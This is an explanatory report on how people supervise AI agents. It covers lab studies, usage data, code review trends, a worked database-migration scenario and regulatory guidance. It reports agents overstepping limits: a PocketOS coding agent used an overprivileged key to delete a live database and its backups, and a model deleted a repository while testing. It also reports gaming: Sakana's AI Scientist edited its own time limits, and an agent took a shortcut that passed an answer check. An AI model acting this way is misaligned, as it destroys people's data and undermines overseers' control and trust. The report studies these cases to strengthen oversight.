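Most participants in these studies were new to the agent, the task or both, and they had no colleagues to ask. On the 2013 Opportunity shift, a newcomer who wondered whether the rover could raise its arm could ask people in the same room who knew.

The way people supervise can change within a few hours. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. They recognised more of the defects without checking more often. Every participant received this feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

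The *Cocoa* researchers saw another change when seven participants used the system for a week. In the laboratory, most people had handed nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. During the week, the seven kept more steps for themselves, especially deep reading and decisions about a project's direction. The first session alone would have given a misleading picture of how these people wanted to divide the work. Rover scientists had far longer to adjust, and were still getting faster at planning weeks after landing.

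Longer experience could also make people worse at catching errors. Half of the requests in the approval-prompt experiment broke the rules, and two-thirds of the programming tasks contained a defect. An agent at work may take hundreds of actions without a serious mistake, which gives its supervisor good reason to relax. Laboratory participants may therefore be more alert than people who use the same agent every day. Researchers can check this only with records of real use.

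The stakes also differ from those in real use. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that "these tasks felt low stakes" and that a serious task would have deserved more checking. Nobody in the permission experiment could lose real money or have their private messages read. People might check each prompt more carefully if their own bank account were at risk or if they had to face colleagues after a mistake. These pressures could offset complacency, but we can't measure by how much from an hour-long session with a stranger's simulated inbox.

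## Fieldwork and usage data on AI agents at work

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to work out what people need to supervise an AI agent. A team of biologists and computer scientists there gives ordinary lab tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and judges whether a scientist would accept how the agents did them. Data & Society, a research institute, published the study in July.

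The team runs the agents on prepared tasks and examines the results, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents at work. Checking agents is the team's research, so its members have more time and expertise for it than most people who use agents for other work.

### From a goal to an action

Passi and Singh call the mismatch between what a person asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The model may misread the goal, or the agent may depart from a sound plan when it hits an obstacle. Their example is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments exceeded the time limit set by users, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

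To oversee an agent despite this gap, a person needs:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its steps and assumptions, in a form the person can interpret.
- **Control** over what it may do, such as which files it can open.
- **Intervention**, the ability to pause, redirect or undo its work in time.

A pause button does not help someone who cannot tell that the agent has gone wrong. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders had concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what an agent has done.

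Passi and Singh sort oversight into steering before a run, real-time monitoring during it and auditing afterwards.

### One fly for the whole group

One of the laboratory's tasks used video of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare how the flies moved when the light was on and when it was off. The lab's accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly, then average those figures across the group.

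The agent's answer passed because it fell within the allowed margin. When the team reviewed the agent's method, they found it had used one heavily labelled fly to represent all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose five flies average 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres a second while the light is on. The group's average is 10, and an agent that uses only the middle fly also gets 10. If it uses only the slowest fly, it gets 6. Either way, the output is a single number that doesn't show which flies were used. Using one fly also discards the differences between flies, which scientists need to judge whether the light affected the whole group or just a few of them.

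This case shows what people can miss when they check an agent's final answer. Passi and Singh do not report how often agents took shortcuts like this, so the case can't be used to estimate how much people usually miss this way.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher could check the data quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could not reveal a one-frame error. Counting starts at zero in the programming language Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame and still produce a plausible plot.

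Passi and Singh discuss this plot under real-time monitoring, but the team checked its agents after they had finished. The plot is therefore better evidence of what a monitoring screen should show than of whether people could keep up with one.

### Ninety messages for two city names

Checking an agent's steps can take far longer than reading its answer. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read it and would still have to work out which messages mattered.

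An agent can write a shorter explanation of its own work, but such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Passi and Singh instead recommend displays that let users click part of the output to see the steps behind it. This would save some searching. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar display, people were faster but not reliably more accurate.

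Fuller instructions might reduce how much of an agent's work people need to check. The laboratory's team debated whether to give agents a "minimal" prompt, with only the goal, the data and the desired output, or a "maximal" one that added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. An ordinary user would welcome that help in a prompt, but would have to write it. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run.

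### Blame without the means to supervise

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control." Passi and Singh argue that statements like this make users responsible for failures they have little chance of preventing. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which compares a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

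They want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share the responsibility. Builders would make the agents' work easier to inspect and steer. Employers would give supervisors time and training, and decide in advance who may halt an agent, cancel its access to other systems or make it repeat a task. Employers would also secure the right to see the relevant logs after an incident.

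The laboratory cases strongly support the claim that users lack the means to supervise agents, but they offer weaker support for the claim about blame because nobody in them is blamed for an agent's mistake. Researchers could test the second claim by tracing real incidents within an organisation to see who had the power to stop the agent and who was held responsible for its mistake.

### How developers describe their own supervision

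For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two studies' similar categories do not independently confirm each other.

These developers supervised mostly before and after the agent's work and rarely watched it live. They set limits, drafted plans with the agent and broke large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. When they noticed trouble, redirecting the agent often failed, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

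Several developers later treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, so their review could miss a step that the agent had listed but skipped. How careful developers were also depended on the job. One approved every line of serious code because colleagues relied on that developer's exact knowledge of how it worked when they made decisions in meetings. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

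Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers a year later for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Fifty-seven per cent said they watched an agent's output and stepped in when needed, which suggests more live monitoring than the interviews do. Habits may have changed since the interviews, or some respondents may count an occasional glance as watching. The most common reason for stepping in, cited by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent cited a risky or destructive command.

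The survey also found that developers who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily do the same for its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Some actions, such as reading a password file or sending data to an outside service, may not show up in the finished code.

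People who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Seventy per cent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who follow the subject may be more honest with themselves about how closely they review actions, so the gap does not mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

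### What Claude Code's records show

Usage records do not depend on people's memory or honesty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off the approval prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

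Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something needs correcting.

That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if experienced users gave the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it runs. People who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who try the product and give up.

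The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People relied partly on the agent to tell them when they were needed. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about five actions when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with at least intermediate expertise.

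Expertise here means knowledge of the task, such as an accountant's knowledge of what a bookkeeping script must check, not necessarily programming skill. This supports Passi and Singh's emphasis on knowledge. However, a Claude model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Yet users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and they see it while changing course is still easy, so they may reject it because they prefer another approach rather than because they have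 found a mistake.

Anthropic used these figures to argue for handing most approvals to software. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans started in "auto mode", where a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

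Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The classifier may not explain the whole difference, because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts tire people, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

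### What a log cannot record

Usage records alone cannot establish whether users who approve 97 per cent of requests read them first. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a user who read each one and refused the other three would have the same approval rate as a user who refused three at random without reading any. There is good reason to suspect that inattention is common, since only 13.6 per cent of the paid testers in an Anthropic experiment refused a planted dangerous command.

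The time between prompt and click would help a little in showing whether users consider what they approve. Someone who approves a long command in half a second probably hasn't considered it, but a slow approval may mean the user was thinking or doing something else. Researchers could learn more by occasionally asking people, just after they click, what they have approved.

An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention, but not that they were right to interrupt. In 32 per cent of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent because they already had enough help to continue alone. To find out whether an interruption improved the work, researchers would need to know what the agent would otherwise have done. They could save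 a copy of the agent and its files at that moment, let the copy continue in a sealed environment, and ask an expert to compare the results. To find cases where people should have interrupted, they would need to audit runs that nobody stopped.

Records from one company's product also leave out what happens elsewhere, so Anthropic could not see whether customers later reviewed an agent's work in their own systems. Its classifier sometimes made the opposite error, detecting human involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its figures for human involvement, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, as upper bounds.

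Auto mode will make approvals an even poorer measure of supervision, because a user who is never asked for approval gives no approvals to count, however closely they are watching.

### The review bottleneck

Pull requests are another record of supervision at software companies. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the shared code.

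In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the pull requests each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for work by AI.

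Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI to review the work as well.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the shift | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
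| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that people reviewed closely fell, but the number rose because total volume grew. For every 100 pull requests before the shift, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that reached the product without any human review grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

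Reviewers do not seem to have been easier on AI's work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Human attention was scarce for all code, and pull requests with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to completion.

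The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It may mean that the AI reviewers caught enough problems, or that many earlier human reviews had caught few. But developers usually reverse a change because they have noticed a problem, and code that nobody has read may contain faults that take longer to surface. The study could not measure incidents or how hard the code would be to maintain.

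This was one company, with no limit on its spending on AI tools and a public target to meet, so others may see a smaller shift. The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the typical rate for those with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people caused much of it.

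Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub got no review. The reviews that did take place came largely from other AI agents. When people took part, they often gave an agent further instructions rather than writing their own assessment of its work. A project can therefore have plenty of review activity without anybody having decided whether the code is sound.

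### Teams that direct agents

A pull request can involve a second person in supervising an agent, but it records only the end of the work. Field studies of whole teams directing AI agents, comparable to Vertesi's work with rover scientists, seem to be very rare. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, observed experienced developers individually, in 40-minute sessions, as they used agents on their own projects.

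Two studies hint at how teams divide the work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model. The person supervising the agent therefore lacked part of the control that Passi and Singh consider necessary. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 21 per cent of developers said they relied on another developer to review an agent's code, although half required extra human review for high-risk changes.

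Colleagues may also review the wrong people's work most closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5 per cent of the open-source pull requests made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. When work was done with AI, projects approved it faster and with less scrutiny if it came from contributors with little ownership than if it came from core members. The pattern was reversed for work done without AI. Some of these changes may have been small and safe, but people who know a program less well are less likely to spot an agent's mistake in it.

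Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in their answers, compared with 2.1 per cent for differences between kinds of work. How closely a team supervises an agent may therefore depend more on who started it than on what it is doing, although the survey did not compare colleagues on the same team.

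## Rover practices that could organize agent oversight

Vertesi (2023) argued in *NASA's Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI* that employers should stop treating AI as a substitute for workers and build teams in which machines extend what people can do. She wrote that most talk about AI assumes a "replacement myth" in which machines can and will take over human jobs. Even people who keep their jobs may end up doing "ghost work", dull piecemeal tasks such as labelling data for a system whose makers hope it will soon work without human help. A rover, by contrast, goes where people cannot and detects infrared light they cannot see, and people turn its data into science.

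Vertesi added that rovers avoid many disputes over data because they collect pictures and distances on Mars rather than facts about people. She also thought shared responsibility leads people to care for the machine, and had seen engineers cry when dust storms threatened Spirit and Opportunity. When companies build teams like this, she claimed, many of AI's ethical problems "vanish". She has consulted for NASA teams, so she has some stake in their reputation.

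A rover replaces no workers on Mars, since there were none, but software has taken over some of the team's tasks on Earth. In December 2025, Claude chose waypoints for Perseverance, a task rover planners normally do. In NASA's announcement, JPL roboticist Vandi Verma looked forward to kilometre-long drives "while minimizing operator workload". Anthropic expects the team to use the saved time for more drives and more analysis. If so, the model replaces people in one task and extends what the team can achieve, so Vertesi's two categories overlap. Planners' jobs depend on whether managers use the saved hours for more science or for a smaller team.

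Her point about data has also weakened. She objected that companies train generative AI on writers' work without their consent, and a model trained on human writing has now planned a rover's drives. Office agents also often handle information about people, and affection for a customer-service agent would do little to protect the customers.

Vertesi suggested that offices could use an agent that looks up dialogue for scriptwriters, and bots that help a software team communicate in meetings and find errors in its code. Both would leave the decisions with the team, but she reported no trial of either.

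Her argument is more useful for understanding how people organise themselves around a machine. In November 2025 she gave a talk on what NASA's teams could teach people who work with AI. CNTR's *Participatory design, human-AI systems, and imaginaries* (2025), a response from a research centre at Brown University, discusses her point that people usually picture one person operating an AI system and should also imagine how a team would use it. Its writer wondered whether rover teams' habits were only adaptations to a scarce and distant machine. A company could still borrow particular practices if it checks that the conditions that made them work on a rover team also exist in its own office.

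### Five people and two agents

Suppose an online furniture shop has 400,000 customer records in an old database, and AI agents will move them to a new one between Monday and Wednesday. Five people take part:

- The aims lead, who runs customer service, decides what the move has to achieve.
- The billing specialist knows what the records mean and which ones are unusual.
- The safety lead, a database engineer from another department, judges what could lose or expose data.
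- The first operator instructs and watches the agents on Monday and Wednesday.
- The second operator does the same on Tuesday.

One agent, the mover, copies the records. Another, the checker, can read both databases but cannot change either.

### Separate aims from safety

An engineer on the Opportunity mission could refuse part of a plan even when all the scientists were happy with it. The shop needs a similar division of roles because the aims lead wants the new database running before a sale on Thursday. Someone who has promised to meet that deadline will find it harder to admit that a backup looks incomplete. The safety lead has made no such promise and reports to a different manager.

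This works only if the safety lead knows the database well and keeps talking to the people who want the work done, as rover engineers did. A safety lead who first sees the plan on Wednesday can do little except approve it or disrupt the schedule.

There seem to be no experiments comparing human teams that supervise agents with and without this division. Researchers have, however, separated the AI that does the work from the AI that checks it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. Four of these methods used a second model as a critic, which started afresh, ran its own tests and reported problems, but could not change the work.

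On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, adding a critic raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and the cost by 13 to 25 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, it raised the share solved by 3.9 to 6.6 points and the cost by at most 4 per cent. Rejecting an agent's first attempt to finish and telling it to keep working helped about as much on the repair tasks but raised the cost by roughly half.

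Results varied widely around the averages, and some models gained nothing from some of the critics. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which also made the critic. The benchmarks count correctly finished tasks, so they show that a separate checker finds mistakes but not that it would recognise a dangerous action.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that models tend to approve their own work. Reviewing the work in a fresh session helped, but there was no evidence that repeating the review in the same session did. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) adds other ways to make a reviewer independent, such as giving it no memory of earlier reviews or using a different developer's model, though models from different developers may still make the same errors.

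*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026) describes an evaluator that reads the operational database instead of the agent's conversation. Only the evaluator can declare the agent's work finished.

The shop's checker works this way. If the mover reports that it has copied all 400,000 records, the checker counts them. It also looks for every customer number, because 500 missing customers and 500 duplicates would leave the total unchanged.

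### Settle intent before anyone writes commands

Rover scientists worked out much of what they wanted by talking, and most groups in a field test neglected a form that asked them to state their purposes. The shop therefore holds a 90-minute planning meeting on Monday morning, before anyone instructs the mover.

The aims lead first asks for "all active customers". The billing specialist objects that 6,000 people have closed their accounts but still have furniture under guarantee. The safety lead adds that customers who refused marketing emails must not start receiving them. By the end, the group has written down a purpose for each main step and anything that must not happen. One line reads, "Move closed accounts too, because their guarantees are still valid."

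The mover then drafts a plan, and the group checks it against this list. Before anyone speaks, each person writes down an objection or "none". Rover scientists answered aloud, and one admitted that it helped to sound enthusiastic. Written answers make it easier for the most junior person to disagree with the aims lead.

The meeting is worth holding only if the people there know things that the agent does not. Editing plans brought no reliable benefit in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, but its participants were unfamiliar with the work, while the billing specialist has dealt with these guarantees for years. Claude Code's users also seem to have more to contribute when they review plans, since they reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

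A case from Zhang and colleagues shows why the list should include things that must be preserved. They instructed the model Qwen3.7-Max to test its finished work. While preparing another test, it deleted the project's repository, including a component that the finished system needed, and failed the task. The same model passed without the instruction. The researchers also wanted the work to remain intact after testing, but they had not included that in the instruction.

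### Rehearse risky actions on a copy

During Spirit's memory fault, engineers tried commands on test equipment at JPL before sending them to Mars. The shop does something similar on Monday afternoon, when the mover transfers 5,000 records between copies of the two databases.

The billing specialist then checks 50 of the transferred records by hand and finds that the mover has misread blanks under "marketing emails", which meant no in the old database but mean yes in the new one. Correcting this takes an hour. If the mistake had been made on the live database, thousands of people could have received advertising they had never agreed to.

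If a fault affects one record in a hundred, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including an affected record. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300 records. The billing specialist therefore chooses awkward cases on purpose, such as closed accounts and two customers at one address, while the checker compares all 5,000 records.

Rehearsing an agent's actions on a copy of a system is safe only if the agent cannot reach the live system. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a separate place for trying out changes, at PocketOS, which makes rental software. According to the company's chief executive, the agent ran into a problem with its login details and decided to solve it alone (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).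 It used a digital key that gave it far more access than the task required (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1469*) and deleted the live database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, but these were not enough to protect the real database during a rehearsal. The shop instead gives its agents credentials that work only on copies of the database, and the safety lead keeps a backup in an account that no agent can access.

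The operator should also let the rehearsal fail, which JPL's "gremlins" did not do. If the operator corrects the marketing fault without telling the others, they won't know to look for it on Tuesday.

### Hand over hypotheses and intent

On Monday evening the first operator tells the second, face to face, that the mover slowed down after about 3,000 records. The first operator suspects that the new database is checking every postal address, but adds that a faulty connection would look the same. A log would show the slowdown but not this reasoning. They agree to see whether the mover speeds up again on records without an address. If it does, the database is probably the cause.

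On Tuesday evening the second operator reports that 212 records failed to copy, probably because some customers opened two accounts with the same email address. The billing specialist wants to keep both accounts, since each has its own guarantees. If the first operator did not know this on Wednesday morning, "remove the duplicates" would seem like a sensible instruction.

The evidence for this kind of handover comes mainly from the studies of nurses, and agent logs are probably harder to use than a nurse's list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that these logs can be long, repetitive and loosely structured, so even a complete record may not help the next person much. There seem to be no studies of people handing over responsibility for an agent, so the benefit for the shop is an inference.

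A good handover also needs time when both operators are present, and an outgoing operator who can separate what happened from possible explanations. Otherwise, a confident wrong guess could mislead the next shift. The same risk is a reason to give the checker less of the history than the operators get. Zhang and colleagues tested critics with and without the full record of the first agent's steps. The record helped on command-line tasks, gave mixed results on software repairs, and made the critics less useful on visual tasks such as building a game. The shop's checker can work from the databases and the list of aims, without the second operator's theory about duplicate emails.

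The mover needs a handover too if Wednesday's work starts in a new session without the earlier conversation. The operator adds the reasons to the mover's instructions, including why it must keep both accounts.

### Decide who may refuse and who may stop the machine

A tactical uplink lead could refuse a risky movement by Opportunity, and software could halt a drive that passed its tilt limit. The shop writes down similar powers on Monday:

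- Any of the five people may stop the agents at any time without asking permission, but only the safety lead may restart them.
- The safety lead may refuse any step. The aims lead can appeal to the technology director, but not on the ground that the sale starts on Thursday.
- Software stops the mover if more than 400 records fail, which is 0.1 per cent of the total, or if it tries to use a key outside its list.
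- If an action needs approval and nobody is available, the agents wait.

People will use these powers only if they aren't penalized for stopping. If managers blame the second operator for a two-hour delay caused by a false alarm, that operator may hesitate the next time.

Like Spirit's crippled mode, the stop must not depend on the part that has gone wrong, so the shop's staff can stop the mover by cancelling its key. But PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to read the command and react. The shop therefore denies permission for deletion beforehand, by giving the mover no key that could delete the old database.

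Stopping is easy until Wednesday afternoon because the shop still runs on the old database. After the switch, new orders go into the new database, and simply switching back would lose them. Before the switch, the safety lead therefore has to test a way to copy new orders back to the old database.

The experiment in which naming one AI agent as safety lead made a team safer gives some support for naming a responsible person here.

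### Twenty-eight hours of work

The following is an estimate for the shop.

| Activity | Who takes part | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting, 1.5 hours | All five people | 7.5 |
| Rehearsal, 3 hours | First operator and safety lead, with the billing specialist for 1 hour | 7 |
| Two handovers, half an hour each | Both operators and the safety lead | 3 |
| Watching the live move, 4 hours on each of two days | One operator at a time | 8 |
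| Approving the switch, half an hour | Aims lead, safety lead and first operator | 1.5 |
| Approving deletion of the old database a month later, half an hour | Aims lead and safety lead, separately | 1 |
| **Total** | | **28** |

An operator working alone might spend only the eight hours of watching, so the arrangement takes 20 more hours. Suppose an outage like the one at PocketOS would leave 40 employees unable to work for ten hours each, or 400 staff hours in total. The extra 20 hours would save as much staff time as they take if they reduced the chance of such an outage by five percentage points, say from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. If the chance was already only 1 per cent, saved staff time would not justify them. The risk of lost records and angry customers might justify them, but the shop would have to estimate how much those harms would cost it.

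The second move should take less work, because the shop could reuse its list of aims and stop rules, much as rover scientists reused old activities.

Most of what the agents do needs no meeting at all. They will read, count and copy records thousands of times, and software can check this work and repeat a batch that fails. People should spend their time on actions that are hard to reverse or affect many customers at once:

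- switching the shop to the new database
- deleting the old one
- sending messages to customers
- giving an agent access to more data or systems

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. One of its examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them. That permission lasts for one session. Users can relax the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with passwords or customer data.

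### Article 14 and its two-person check

The European Union's AI Act will make some human oversight compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
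- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state

The last requirement resembles the shop's stop rule, which also calls for somewhere safe to stop. But Article 14 itself does not require a planning meeting, a handover between shifts, or a safety judge who is independent of the people who want the result.

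The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who has seen the first verdict may simply agree with it. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the system's operator. They may also work for the same organisation, so their checks may not be fully independent.

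The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the people with the most to lose from a wrong match could therefore go without a second check.

None of this binds companies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

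The Act would probably not treat moving customer records as a high-risk use, so even after 2027 the furniture shop could leave the whole job to one tired operator. The Act would probably cover an agent that decided which customers could buy a sofa on credit.

### What governments advise

Official guidance on agents goes further than Article 14, though most of it is voluntary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance with five other agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, as CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced on 1 May. It recommends much of what the shop does:

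- separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them
- tests in a sandbox before an agent works on live systems
- a way to return the system to an earlier, working version
- a default under which agents stop and consult a person when they are uncertain

The guidance also leaves the decision about when an action needs human approval to a system's designers or operators, never to the agent. Otherwise, an agent that misjudged a deletion as routine would also decide that it needed no approval.

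The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. This recommendation needs more caution because the agents may miss the same problems, like the AI reviewers that all missed the same seven errors in Litvak's test. A person who sees that the agents have already approved an action may also check it less closely. It would be safer to record the person's verdict before showing them the agents' verdicts.

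Singapore's framework divides responsibility for agents among leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. At the accounting firm PwC, which uses agents to draft parts of internal reports, the owner of each use is accountable for it, and specialists check every draft before anyone relies on it. As IMDA describes it, PwC's risk team advises on controls, whereas an engineer on Opportunity could refuse. Advice may be enough for a draft that a specialist will read anyway, but it would be a weak safeguard for the shop's database.

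The framework also recommends checking whether oversight still works by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate does not prove carelessness, so the shop's safety lead could occasionally plant a harmless error in the rehearsal and see whether the operator finds it.

In Australia, *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of a standard that the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published in June 2026, requires government agencies to assign responsibility for their AI agents and make people accountable for the resulting decisions. The DTA suggests a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which agents run by themselves while people watch and intervene when necessary. That would suit Tuesday's copying, because the operator has time to notice a fault and the mover can repeat a failed batch. It would not have saved PocketOS's database. The joint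 guidance recommends that a person approve the deletion of critical records beforehand.

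## Where the comparison between rovers and AI agents fails

The furniture shop has five people supervising two agents. Elsewhere the ratio is often reversed, with one person running several agents at once.

### One person, several agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually had three running. The most each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, and one could also send small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. They often started another agent because they were waiting for the first. Someone running five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

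Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run "fan-out". Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of uncrewed aircraft, give this formula:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. Neglect time divided by interaction time gives the number of other machines the person can attend to while the first works alone. Adding one for the first machine gives the total the person can manage.

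If an agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can run 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. But if 5 minutes is only enough to skim the agent's closing message, and a proper check takes 20, one person can run only 20/20 + 1 = 2. Someone who tried to check five agents properly would need 100 minutes for each round, and each agent would sit idle for 60 of those minutes, so the person would be tempted to go back to skimming.

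Even with 5-minute checks, five agents would keep the person busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three agents would keep the person busy 60 per cent of the time, which is below that threshold.

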